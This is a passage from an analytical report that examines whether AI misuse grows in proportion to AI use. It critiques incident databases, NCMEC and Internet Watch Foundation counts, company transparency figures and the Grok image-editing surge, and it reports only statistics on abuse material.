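News fatigue has the opposite effect. Suppose use and misuse both triple again, bringing misuse to 30,000 cases, but editors no longer treat an ordinary voice-cloning scam as news, so the recorded share falls back to 1 percent. The count stays at 300 and the calculated elasticity is 0, although the true value is 1. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes both biases in the AI Incident Database and suggests that underreporting is probably much the larger, but measures neither.

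Several combinations of these effects could explain the published trends. Booth reports that entries about malicious actors have risen eightfold since 2022, and Atherton told Booth that part of the overall rise in incidents reflects closer media scrutiny. Entries about AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, but people may have produced less of it or journalists may have tired of reporting it. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. AI coverage has therefore not simply become more negative, but the volume of AI news is a poor measure of how much people use AI.

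Sean McGregor, who heads the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, expects the problem to get worse for misuse in particular. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) writes, "We are approaching an infinity." Cataloguing individual events works for rare, conspicuous ones such as plane crashes, but badly for scam calls.

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to correct for attention statistically, with methods that health agencies use when case counts are incomplete. For deepfakes, they adjust the number of incidents for how often people search Google for "deepfake". They estimate use from the stars, a kind of bookmark, that programmers have given to eight leading open-source tools, and halve the weight of each star every two years. But stars show interest among programmers, and most people who make deepfakes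 today don't need to program. Abraham and colleagues conclude that no such model can determine the risk by itself, and want panels of experts to interpret the results.

In a study of self-driving cars, incidents entered the database after an average delay of 170 days. Counts for the most recent months of any such series will therefore be too low until the late entries are added.

Errors can spread from the databases back to the press. In early 2026, Atherton wrote on the database's blog that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, The Guardian ran a headline about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale and attributed the finding to a study.

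### Hotlines and police

The number of complaints to hotlines and police depends less on press coverage than on who has to report and which questions are on the form. The FBI's internet crime centre began flagging cases that involve synthetic media only in 2022, so it has no earlier counts for comparison. Victims who don't realise that software imitated the caller's voice won't mention AI.

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, to which American companies must report any child sexual abuse material they find on their services. In 2025, reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323 percent and reports of adults enticing children online by 158 percent. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* links both increases to the REPORT Act, a 2024 law that required companies to report these crimes too. The crimes may also have increased, but the totals can't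 show by how much. Just over 300 companies filed reports in 2025, and five of them filed more than three-quarters of the reports, so a change in how one company reports can greatly alter the national totals.

### The CyberTipline's AI reports

NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The number of reports rose 22-fold from 2024 to 2025.

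About 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned the material it was collecting to train its own models, much of it from the public web. It used hashing, which computes a digital fingerprint of each file and compares it with those of known abuse images. These were pictures of real victims, and Amazon said that none of the material it reported was AI-generated, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg investigation. Amazon had also set its scanner to accept loose matches, which it said produced "a high percentage of false positives". None of the 1.1 million reports counts as AI misuse, because no one had used AI to harm anybody in these cases.

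NCMEC now divides the 2025 reports as follows. Most of the figures are minimums, so they add up to slightly less than 1.5 million.

| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1,100,000 |
| Abuse material in other companies' training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse material | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading a file and typing prompts | 30,000 |
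| Users applying AI to an abuse file without typed prompts | 145,000 |
| Other exploitation, such as through chat | 3,000 |
| AI involved, but unclear how | 133,000 |

Without Amazon's reports, between 330,000 and 400,000 remain, depending on whether you add up the smaller categories or subtract from the rounded total. That is five to six times the 2024 figure, but the 2024 figure may need correcting too. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports that year, according to Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*. If all of them came from the same kind of scan and carried the AI label, removing them leaves about 36,000 reports for 2024, and the increase is nine- to elevenfold.

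These differences would greatly change any estimate of elasticity. If the relevant AI use had tripled between the two years, the published totals would give an elasticity of 2.8. Removing Amazon from 2025 alone would give about 1.5, and removing it from both years would give about 2.

Even the corrected totals combine very different kinds of reports. About 7,000 reports, or 0.5 percent of the total, involve users generating or possessing AI-made material, the category closest to what newspaper readers probably imagined. NCMEC adds this category to the two below it in the table to get 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate such material. The larger figure includes attempts that a company may have blocked. NCMEC has published no such breakdown for 2024, so the growth rate of either number is unknown.

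The misunderstanding lasted six months. In July 2025 The New York Times reported 485,000 AI-related reports for the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon, under a headline about AI-generated abuse images flooding the internet. The press release for a Senate bill then cited the article. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, had doubts because interviews for an earlier study had shown that companies ticked the form's single "Generative AI" box for AI-made pictures, text requests and known images that a user had uploaded, among other things. But she could not find out what Amazon meant by it.

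Bloomberg's reporters did so in late January 2026. On the day they published, Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC that at least 78 percent of the half-year's reports had involved no AI-generated material, and asked for a more precise form. NCMEC, which had learned of the false positives only the week before, replied that it was modernising its systems but depended on what companies chose to supply. Amazon told Engadget that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that the reports would lack the details investigators need, which is different from telling NCMEC that AI had not made the images.

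The correction went too far in places, such as when Pfefferkorn wrote that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated abuse material. The 105,000 reports that remained for the first half of 2025 already exceeded the total for all of 2024, and their contents were unknown at the time.

The same reporting form also misses many AI-generated files. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos in the reports as AI-generated. The companies that sent the reports had marked just over 11,000. Companies could flag individual files only from October 2023, but that explains little of the fourteenfold gap. The unmarked files do not offset the inflation caused by one company's scans, because the scans affected the count of AI-related reports, not the count of AI-generated files.

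### Companies' own figures

A company that runs a model can see misuse that never reaches a newspaper or a hotline. Its transparency reports count banned accounts, removed content or reports to the authorities. These counts rise when the company hires more investigators, improves its detection software or widens its rules. They also include some cases where the company prevented the harm. Counts of notices under the EU's Digital Services Act may include the same item more than once, because several users can flag it.

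*Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that better detection pushes the count up, so if the measured misuse rate falls anyway, the true fall was probably larger. A falling rate is therefore more credible than a rising one. This argument assumes that offenders stay as easy to catch as before, so it fails if they learn to disguise their requests or move to open-weight models.

Goldstein and Sastry (2024), in *The PPOu Framework*, observe that no third party verifies whether AI companies would catch a particular kind of misuse. They add that undetected cases may differ systematically from detected ones, for example because careless offenders are easier to catch. Collecting more cases by the same method doesn't fix this bias and can make it worse.

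Threat-intelligence reports are even more selective. Companies publish the operations that seem new, sophisticated or politically important, such as the large cyberattack using Claude that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking what the offenders did with the model, who they were and how often the misuse happened. A good threat-intelligence report can show what they did and sometimes who they were. It can hardly show how often misuse happens, because the company chooses how many cases to write up.

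### What a usable series needs

To test whether misuse keeps pace with use, we need a series of counts based on a stable definition. Mengesha and colleagues propose counting the harmful events in a given period among a given group exposed to a given opportunity for harm. For image abuse, this could mean counting how many of the pictures a service makes of real people each month sexualise someone without consent. A single box marked "Generative AI" does not provide a stable definition because its meaning depends on who ticks it.

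Detection effort must also stay constant throughout the series, though investigators do not have to catch every case. If they find one case in ten in both years, the recorded share cancels out of the elasticity, just as a constant k does. A company could keep its effort constant by checking a random sample of the same size every month with the same method. When it adopts a better detector, it could also run it on any old samples it has kept.

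A count of misuse needs a matching measure of use, so image abuse on one service should be compared with the number of images that service made in the same months. Self-driving cars come closest to this standard, since California requires companies to report both collisions and miles driven. For AI in general, the EU and California require reports only of serious incidents and do not require the authorities to publish them.

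Even well-matched estimates of harm and use leave considerable uncertainty. Mengesha and colleagues give an example about self-harm, which concerns malfunction rather than misuse. They estimate that relevant conversations in the United States grew from 4 million to 12 million between 2024 and 2025, while those in which the chatbot responded badly grew from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the rate of bad responses fell by almost half. After allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the use estimates, they found only a 59 percent probability that use had grown while the rate had fallen.

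Deliberate misuse is harder to measure, because attackers do not disclose it and failed attacks usually go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not determine a trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Misuse is easier to track when it leaves a visible product on a single service. Fontana and colleagues' study of public Grok conversations used a fixed definition and a large sample, and reported the number of image conversations in that sample. Repeating the study every few months with the same method would produce the kind of time series that is missing.

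## Whether reported incidents keep pace with total use

The most direct test of proportional growth covers AI as a whole and is in an appendix to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the July 2026 insurance plan led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC found that reported AI incidents rose 3.77-fold from 2023 to 2025 while AI use rose 19.26-fold, so the ratio of incidents to use fell to 19.6 percent of its 2023 level.

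AIUC and many of its co-authors have an interest in the result. The co-authors include people from the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as academics. The plan argues that insurers could offer billions of dollars of cover for AI agents by 2030, and a falling incident rate makes AI look easier to insure. But the plan also warns that AI is becoming harder to insure, and the appendix lists many of its own weaknesses.

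### How AIUC built its two indices

The incident index combines four series:

- entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative AI or other leading general-purpose models
- OpenAI's disclosures, which average the notices it received under the EU's Digital Services Act, the moderation actions it took on its own initiative and the pieces of content it reported to NCMEC
- Anthropic's disclosures, which average its account bans and its reports to NCMEC
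- lawsuits from a George Washington University database, of which 173 were about relevant AI systems and began between 2023 and 2025

The use index combines monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the tokens that AI providers processed, and business spending on access to models. AIUC gave business spending double weight because it thought the other four series mainly reflected consumer use. It rejected the companies' total revenue, partly because a subscription costs the same no matter how much the customer uses it.

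AIUC then recalculated the ratio with each series left out in turn, and again with each pair left out. Leaving out one series gave a 2025 ratio between 11.2 percent (without ChatGPT's weekly users) and 30.9 percent (without the AI Incident Database). The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 variants.

The exception excludes the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, leaving only the two companies' disclosures. These have almost no data for 2023: the EU figures didn't exist yet, and Anthropic had neither published a count of bans nor reported any content to NCMEC. The base-year figure therefore comes only from OpenAI's child-safety reports, and the incident index rises 145.8-fold. AIUC attributes the increase mainly to the missing data.

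### A problem with the averages

AIUC describes each index as a simple average of its series, with each series set to 1 in 2023, but its published results can't have come from that calculation. If the company disclosures alone average 145.8 in 2025, adding one series that roughly doubled and another that tripled would leave an average of at least about 50, but the published figure is 3.77.

The incident figures do fit a different calculation, which sets each series to 1 in 2025 and works backwards. Suppose one series doubles and another grows a hundredfold. If both start at 1, their average rises 51-fold. If both end at 1, they start at 0.5 and 0.01, so their average rises only 3.9-fold, from 0.255 to 1. In the second method, the slowest-growing series has the most influence on the result. Applied to AIUC's incident data, this method gives 3.8 for the whole index, 5.9 without the AI Incident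 Database and 2.5 without OpenAI's disclosures, compared with the 3.77, 5.94 and 2.54 that AIUC published.

If AIUC did calculate the index this way, the agreement among 44 variants is weaker evidence than it looks. All 44 include press reports, lawsuits or both, and either of these slow-growing series is enough to keep the index low. With a simple average, the incident index would have risen about 50-fold. The use index would also have changed, but the published figures don't show by how much, so it is unclear whether the ratio would still have fallen.

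### What the elasticities look like

AIUC also compared individual series in pairs, which avoids the averaging problem. It did not calculate elasticities, but they follow from its figures.

| Comparison | Growth in incidents | Growth in use | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full indices, 2023–2025 | 3.77-fold | 19.26-fold | 0.45 |
| Without the AI Incident Database | 5.94-fold | 19.26-fold | 0.60 |
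| Without ChatGPT's weekly users | 3.77-fold | 33.58-fold | 0.38 |
| Public incidents and business spending, 2023–2025 | 2.2-fold | 25-fold | 0.24 |
| Lawsuits and business spending, 2023–2025 | 3.0-fold | 25-fold | 0.34 |
| OpenAI's moderation and its messages, 2024–2025 | 5.1-fold | 5.8-fold | 0.93 |

Each time use doubles, incidents rise by about 18 percent at the lowest of these values and about 91 percent at the highest. This wide range suggests that the comparisons measure different things.

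The lowest estimate compares public incidents with business spending, which is a poor measure of the use that leads to those incidents. Business spending includes uses such as sorting invoices, which are unlikely to cause a public incident, and leaves out deepfakes made with free apps. AIUC says most of the incidents in its index involve consumers.

ChatGPT's weekly users are a better comparison for public incidents. According to Mengesha and colleagues, they rose from 140 million in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, a roughly sixfold increase. Public incidents rose 2.2-fold, which gives an elasticity of about 0.43. If the true number of incidents kept pace with users, the share that reached the database must have fallen by almost two-thirds in two years. That is a large fall, but it could have happened, because the database has few editors and journalists tire of familiar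 stories.

### Errors, lawsuits and benefit

None of the first five rows of the table measures misuse alone. Many of the public incidents are accidents, and many of the lawsuits don't involve users who meant harm. For example, the litigation database includes the Toronto Star's copyright suit against OpenAI and a defamation claim over false statements that ChatGPT generated. The number of suits also depends on how many lawyers think they can win.

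Misuse probably grew faster than incidents as a whole, since the MIT tracker shows the share of intentional incidents rising. If, for illustration, misuse had gone from 40 to 60 percent of public incidents, it would have grown 3.3-fold, and its elasticity with respect to business spending would be 0.37 instead of 0.24, still far below 1.

A bigger problem is that the use index doesn't measure benefit. Tokens are the clearest example, because a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, may process many times more of them for a slightly better answer. Google's count also includes the AI it has built into ordinary web searches. Business spending, by contrast, understates growth in benefit, because AIUC did not adjust it for the falling price of a given level of performance.

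If American consumers' benefit from chatbots grew at the pace Brynjolfsson and colleagues found, it would rise about 3.3-fold in two years, far less than the 19-fold rise in AIUC's use index. The elasticity with respect to benefit would then be about 0.66 for public incidents and about 1.1 for AIUC's full incident index. This comparison is rough because the benefit estimate comes from a later period, but it illustrates how incidents could lag far behind use and still keep pace with usefulness.

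Each of these slopes is based on at most three yearly points, so an unusual first or last year would also change the slope, and no one could tell from the data that the year was unusual.

### Why OpenAI's own figures are nearly proportional

The comparison between OpenAI's moderation figures and its message figures is the closest to like for like, because both cover one company's users. It is also the only comparison in which growth is close to proportional.

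One likely reason is that software does much of the counting. If use grows sixfold, a program that scans every upload can flag six times as many files, but a newspaper won't run six times as many stories about chatbots. The recorded share of misuse is therefore less likely to shrink as use grows.

The share of misuse that was recorded may even have risen, since AIUC suspects that OpenAI invested more in detection. If the true elasticity were 0.45, as in the full indices, misuse would have grown only 2.2-fold while messages grew 5.8-fold. OpenAI's detection rate would then have had to rise 2.3-fold within a year, which is possible because the company was still building its detection systems.

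The two figures are also not fully comparable. The messages come from around the world, but two of the three moderation series cover only the European Union. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, such as removing a link and closing an account. Warnings count as actions too. The notices are allegations, and OpenAI found that some of the reported content broke no rule. It cautions that changes in products, policies or methods can make one year hard to compare with another.

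In 2024 OpenAI withdrew a feature that made shared ChatGPT links discoverable, and it removed the existing links in bulk. These removals made up more than 80 percent of the actions it took on its own initiative that year. AIUC sensibly excluded them because they reflected a change in the product, not an increase in misuse. Including them would have made the 2024 figure for that series more than five times as high, and its growth to 2025 correspondingly lower.

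The answer also depends on how one measures use. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* reports that ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled between November 2024 and November 2025, while visits to its website grew only 1.5-fold. Epoch AI, a research group, suggests that people were moving from the website to the app. Moderation rose 5.1-fold, which gives an elasticity of about 1.5 relative to weekly users. The average user became more likely to cause a recorded violation because people were sending more messages, even though each message became slightly less likely to lead to one.

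### OpenAI's child-exploitation reports

OpenAI's reports of child exploitation rose much faster than use of its products. In a letter to two US senators, an OpenAI policy head wrote that the company filed 947 reports with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2024 (Park, 2024). OpenAI filed 75,027 in the first half of 2025, about 79 times as many.

The number of ChatGPT users grew far less. Mengesha and colleagues give 300 million weekly users for January 2025, between the two figures already mentioned. If growth was steady between the dates of these three figures, the number of users rose about 2.4-fold from the middle of one half-year to the middle of the other. The elasticity would then be about 5, so reports would have risen more than thirtyfold for each doubling of users, which is more than any plausible change in users' character could explain.

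Part of the rise came from OpenAI including less content in each report. The 947 reports in 2024 contained 3,252 pieces of content, or 3.4 each. The 75,027 reports in 2025 contained 74,559, or just under one each. Content grew 23-fold, and the remaining factor of about 3.5 in the growth of reports reflects their smaller size. Some reports only add information to earlier ones, and the same image can count more than once if it appears in different accounts.

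Even a 23-fold rise is about four times the growth in ChatGPT messages between 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's detection and its products both changed around this time. In December 2024 Park described scanning for abuse material that users tried to upload to OpenAI's image tools. By September 2025 ChatGPT accepted images, videos and other files, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). OpenAI compared uploads with known abuse images and used a classifier trained to recognise uncatalogued material. The company reported both uploads and written requests.

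The new features also gave offenders more ways to misuse ChatGPT. OpenAI found users uploading abuse images and asking for detailed descriptions, or working the images into sexual role play. ChatGPT's popular image generator arrived in March 2025, halfway through the second period. The published totals don't separate uploads from requests, or successful misuse from attempts that OpenAI blocked, so they can't show how much each change contributed.

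Over the next year, by contrast, reports probably grew more slowly than use. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, containing 126,226 pieces of content. Both figures are 1.7 times those of a year earlier, so the number of pieces per report hardly changed. If ChatGPT still had the 850 million weekly users it had in December 2025, its user base had grown about 2.1-fold since the first half of 2025. That gives an elasticity of about 0.7, or lower if the number of users kept rising.

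The fall from 5 to 0.7 in one year probably happened because OpenAI greatly expanded its scanning before mid-2025 and changed it less afterwards, rather than because offenders changed. The later figure is therefore the better guide to how misuse grows with use, although it compares only two half-years and relies on an assumed number of users. It could also be too low if banned offenders moved to other services or learned to avoid detection.

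The figures for late 2026 may again be hard to compare. On November 16, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool and messages that interrupt harmful behaviour and direct people to help. Better detection would raise the number of reports, while successful interruptions would lower it.

### Anthropic's bans

Anthropic publishes its figures every six months, which makes abrupt changes easier to see. The series starts with the second half of 2024, for which Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts. The latest figures, from Anthropic (2026), cover the first half of 2026.

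| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Successful appeals | Sent to NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 421 pieces of content |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 613 pieces of content |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 5,005 pieces of content |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 15,079 reports |

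Bans of Claude accounts fell by 37 percent in early 2025, doubled in the following half-year and then rose nearly eightfold. The transparency reports don't include matching counts of users or messages, so we can't calculate how strongly bans respond to changes in use. But if bans had changed in proportion to use, use of Claude would have fallen by more than a third in early 2025, when demand for AI was growing fast.

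Many of the banned accounts probably had little to do with misuse. Anthropic's first report described bans for breaking its usage policy. By January 2026, the listed grounds also included breaking its terms of service or its rules on which countries it serves (Anthropic, 2026). Someone who uses Claude for homework from an unsupported country can therefore be counted among the banned accounts.

A single operation can also account for thousands of bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes services that resell Claude access to AI developers in China, where Anthropic doesn't offer it commercially. Some of these developers used Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. One reseller managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and such services replace each account that Anthropic bans.

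Enforcement seems to have changed in 2026. Nearly 11 percent of appeals succeeded in the first half of the year, up from between 3 and 4 percent in the three earlier periods. Anthropic may have begun banning accounts on weaker evidence or become more willing to admit mistakes. Either change would make the 11.4 million bans a poor measure of how much misuse had grown.

The child-safety figures are more informative, because the latest report separates them by detection method. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic looked only for known abuse images. It had added classifiers by the end of the year, and the amount of content it reported rose eightfold from the first half to the second. The classifiers may not explain most of that rise, because in the first half of 2026 the classifier for new material accounted for only 2,018 of the 15,079 reports, while matches with known images accounted for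 12,614.

Matches with known images therefore rose about twentyfold in a year, although the earlier figure counts pieces of content and the later one counts reports. Users may have uploaded far more abuse material, or Anthropic may have scanned more uploads against a longer list of known images. The number of uploads Anthropic scanned in each period would help distinguish these explanations.

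## Which image and video abilities brought abuse

Company-wide totals combine every use of a company's models, so they can't show which abilities attracted offenders. Image and video models are easier to study because their abilities arrived at different times. Each generation has produced sharper and more accurate pictures, and at certain points models also gained abilities with an obvious use in sexual abuse: depicting a particular real person, producing nudity, editing an uploaded photograph and making video. If abuse follows general image quality, it should rise with every better model. If it follows these specific abilities, it should jump when one of them becomes easy to use and change much less at other times.

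### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

Two models that drew pictures from written descriptions reached the public in 2022. OpenAI ran DALL-E 2 on its own computers and at first admitted people from a waiting list. It had removed violent and sexual images from the training data, as Anderljung and Hazell describe, which makes a model worse at producing such pictures. OpenAI also screened requests, and sometimes blocked harmless ones, such as a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. When OpenAI dropped the waiting list that September, it reported that more than 1.5 million people were making over two million images a day.

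Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 for anyone to download. Its training data still contained sexual images, and users could delete its safety filter. Legitimate uptake was also fast, and by October more than 200,000 developers had downloaded or licensed the model, according to Stability AI. But within about a month of the release, US congresswoman Anna Eshoo had called for an investigation into its misuse in a letter that listed pornography, violent imagery and political propaganda.

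Nobody could count the abusive images that Stable Diffusion's users made at home. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and works to remove online child sexual abuse material, made an early measurement of AI-made abuse. In one month of 2023 it found 20,254 AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum, examined about 11,000 of them, and judged 2,978 to be criminal. There is no matching figure for ordinary images, so these numbers don't give a misuse rate.

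DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion differed in their training data, filters and how people could access them. Even with a good count of abuse for each model, researchers could not have separated the effects of these differences.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 makes a cleaner comparison with the August version. It came from the same company three months later and was also free to download, but Stability AI had removed sexual images from its training data. Users complained about the results. The filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people, and Stability AI released version 2.1 with a milder filter two weeks later. The filtering gave limited protection against abuse because anyone who already had the August version could keep using it, and users could train the new version on the kind of images that Stability AI had removed.

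### Model variants that depict real people

Adjusting an image model takes far less computing power than retraining all of it. With a technique called low-rank adaptation, a user trains a small add-on file on a few dozen pictures and leaves the original model unchanged. The add-on can teach the model a painting style or one person's face. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026), an ordinary home computer can do this training in minutes. The files are small, work offline and are easy to pass on, so removing one from a website has little effect on copies already shared.

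*Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 paper by Will Hawkins, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, reports finding almost 35,000 such variants made to depict identifiable people on Hugging Face and Civitai, two large websites for sharing AI models. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The people depicted ranged from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and 96 percent of the variants targeted women. Many of the variants had descriptions that suggested they were meant for making intimate images.

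That is roughly 430 downloads per variant. The figures are better evidence of what people wanted than of how much abuse took place, because someone who downloads a variant may never run it, may make only harmless pictures, or may make thousands of abusive ones. Stable Diffusion could already draw convincing people, including some celebrities. Users went to extra trouble to make it draw a particular person, usually a woman and sometimes one barely known to the public, which better general image quality would not have let them do.

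The same demand exists among people who abuse children. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, Internet Watch Foundation analysts found 202 variants for making abuse material, some trained to reproduce the likenesses of known victims.

### Still images and videos in the Internet Watch Foundation's counts

The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse for 2025, up 14 percent on 2024. This total combines two very different trends, although taken alone it suggests that abuse grew much more slowly than AI use.

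The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* gives 7,063 realistic items for 2024. Of these, 13 were videos, which leaves about 7,050 still images. The foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586 still images for 2025, and the remaining 3,443 items were videos. The number of reports comes from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

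| Realistic AI-made abuse material | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still images | about 7,050 | 4,586 | down 35 percent |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265-fold |
| Images and videos together | 7,063 | 8,029 | up 14 percent |
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | up 154 percent |

The number of still images fell even though image models improved throughout the period, whereas it should have risen if abuse simply followed image quality. This is weak evidence, however, because the number of reports rose 2.5-fold in the same year. A report usually concerns one web page, which may hold a single picture or hundreds. The average report contained 37 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025, so a few very large collections may have inflated the 2024 total.

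Analysts may also have failed to recognise some of the newer images as AI-made. In 2024 they recorded an image as AI-made only if its source or its metadata (the technical information stored with a file) suggested this. AI-made pictures once had a polished look that helped analysts identify them, but the Internet Watch Foundation reports that by 2025 many were as grainy and badly lit as ordinary photographs. Analysts could identify some images as AI-made only because they knew the victim and knew that the scene had never happened. The foundation classed 449,298 images as child sexual abuse in 2025. If one in 180 of these was an AI-made image that analysts mistook for a photograph, that would account for the whole fall.

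The number of still images then rose again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the foundation found 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. (The annual report's slightly higher figure for 2025 makes the increase 38 percent.) The monthly average was about 2.8 times that of 2025 and 1.8 times that of 2024, so offenders probably hadn't given up still images for video. The 2026 figures don't cover videos, so it's unknown whether those kept rising.

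### Why the rise in video looks like a threshold

The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* reports that the foundation first found such videos in early 2024. These were existing adult films in which someone had replaced a performer's face. The first fully synthetic video followed soon afterwards and looked more like a choppy series of photographs than a film.

Several downloadable video models came out in 2025, and offenders began using them immediately, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026). Users could now make a video from a written description or a single picture. Within a year, analysts saw offenders move from short, simple clips to longer scenes with sound, several people and changes of location.

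Half-yearly figures show how abrupt the change was. The Japan Times (2025) reports 1,286 AI-made videos in the first half of 2025, up from two in the same period of 2024. If these figures are comparable with the annual ones, subtraction gives the other two half-years:

| Period | AI-made abuse videos | Growth over previous half-year |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 2 | |
| July–December 2024 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
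| January–June 2025 | 1,286 | 117-fold |
| July–December 2025 | 2,157 | 1.7-fold |

A constant ratio of misuse to AI use can't produce this pattern. Suppose use of image and video models tripled in 2025. At a constant ratio, the foundation would have found about 39 videos and 21,000 still images. It found 3,443 videos and 4,586 still images. These figures fit the threshold view much better. On that view, there are almost no cases until a tool can produce the material, then cases jump suddenly and grow more slowly afterwards.

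However, the threshold was partly one of quality, since video models already existed in 2024 but worked badly. General improvement and specific abilities are therefore not fully separate, because gradual improvement can have little effect on abuse for years and then a large one when it makes a new kind of abuse practical. Availability also mattered, because people could download the 2025 models and run them without any company's safeguards.

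Someone who favours the proportional view could argue that abusive videos should be compared with all AI-generated videos, not with AI use as a whole. The models that made abusive videos practical to produce also made it practical to produce advertisements, music videos and jokes. If people made 265 times as many ordinary videos in 2025 as in 2024, the misuse rate per video would not have changed. Nobody knows how many videos people made with downloadable models, so the foundation's figures can't show whether that rate changed. They do show that a developer could not have predicted the number of abusive videos from the growth in AI use.

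Video also made the material more severe. UK law sorts child sexual abuse material into three categories, and 65 percent of the AI-made videos fell into the most serious one, compared with 43 percent of other criminal videos. Among still images, 23 percent of the AI-made ones did, compared with 15 percent of the others. The total number of AI-made items rose by only 14 percent, but a much larger share were videos, so the harm probably rose by more than the count.

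Within 2025, though, the videos became less extreme on average. In the first half of the year, 1,006 of them, or 78 percent, were in the most serious category. The full-year total of 2,233 such videos implies 1,227 in the second half, or 57 percent. One possible reason is that a small group of determined offenders adopted the new models first and others followed with milder material. Another is that the analysts changed which websites they examined.

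### What a change in searching could explain

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation respond to reports from the public, companies and police, and they also search for material themselves. The foundation warns against reading its findings as a measure of how common the material is worldwide. If analysts discovered a few websites devoted to AI-made videos in early 2025, the count could have jumped even though the videos had been accumulating for some time. Because a single page can hold hundreds of files, a few discoveries could add a thousand videos.

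Better detection is unlikely to explain the whole jump in AI-made videos. The foundation assessed 451,210 reports in 2025, only 6 percent more than in 2024, so its overall workload hardly changed. Even if its analysts had become ten times as likely to find any given AI-made video, the true number would still have risen 26-fold. More searching for AI material should also have turned up more still images, but the number found fell. The timing also fits the new models, since analysts began to see full-motion video in 2025 that was beyond the tools they had seen offenders use a year earlier.

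Growing realism, by contrast, biases the count downward. In 2024 analysts could easily tell that a choppy video was synthetic. They are more likely to mistake a realistic one for a recording and count it among the other criminal videos. The foundation classified 5.4 percent of the criminal videos it assessed in 2025 as AI-made, but the true share may be higher.

Press reports also suggest that AI video tools have contributed to abuse, though these reports have their own biases. Booth reports that since 2023 the AI Incident Database has recorded more incidents involving deepfake video than self-driving vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. The deepfake incidents include scams and political fakes, so they are weaker evidence about sexual abuse than the foundation's counts.

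### How Grok's editing feature spread abuse

The Grok episode of December 2025 and January 2026 comes closest to a natural experiment on photo editing. Grok could already make images, and in late December Musk announced that X users could also edit any picture on the platform with one click.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) dates the start of the surge to December 29, shortly after Musk's announcement, while Conger and colleagues date it to December 31, when Musk posted the picture of himself in a bikini. Their counts suggest that both events mattered. The center counted 4.6 million Grok images from December 29 to January 8, roughly 200,000 more than Conger and colleagues counted from December 31. By these counts, Grok made about 100,000 images a day on December 29 and 30, probably several times the daily number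 in the preceding week, and nearly half a million a day after Musk's post. These daily figures are rough because the two counts may not cover exactly the same images.

Conger and colleagues based their estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women on an analysis of 525,000 images that Grok posted between January 1 and 7. One AI model picked out the images that contained women and another judged which of those were sexual. The reporters checked a selection by hand and then applied the resulting share to all 4.4 million images.

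The Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample of 20,000 images. An AI tool marked 12,995 of them, or 65 percent, as realistic sexualised pictures of people, which implies about three million in total. The center counted pictures of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so some would have looked like ordinary holiday photos. It also found 101 sexualised images of people who were clearly children and checked these by hand. From these, it estimated a total of about 23,000. Because the sample contained so few cases, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000.

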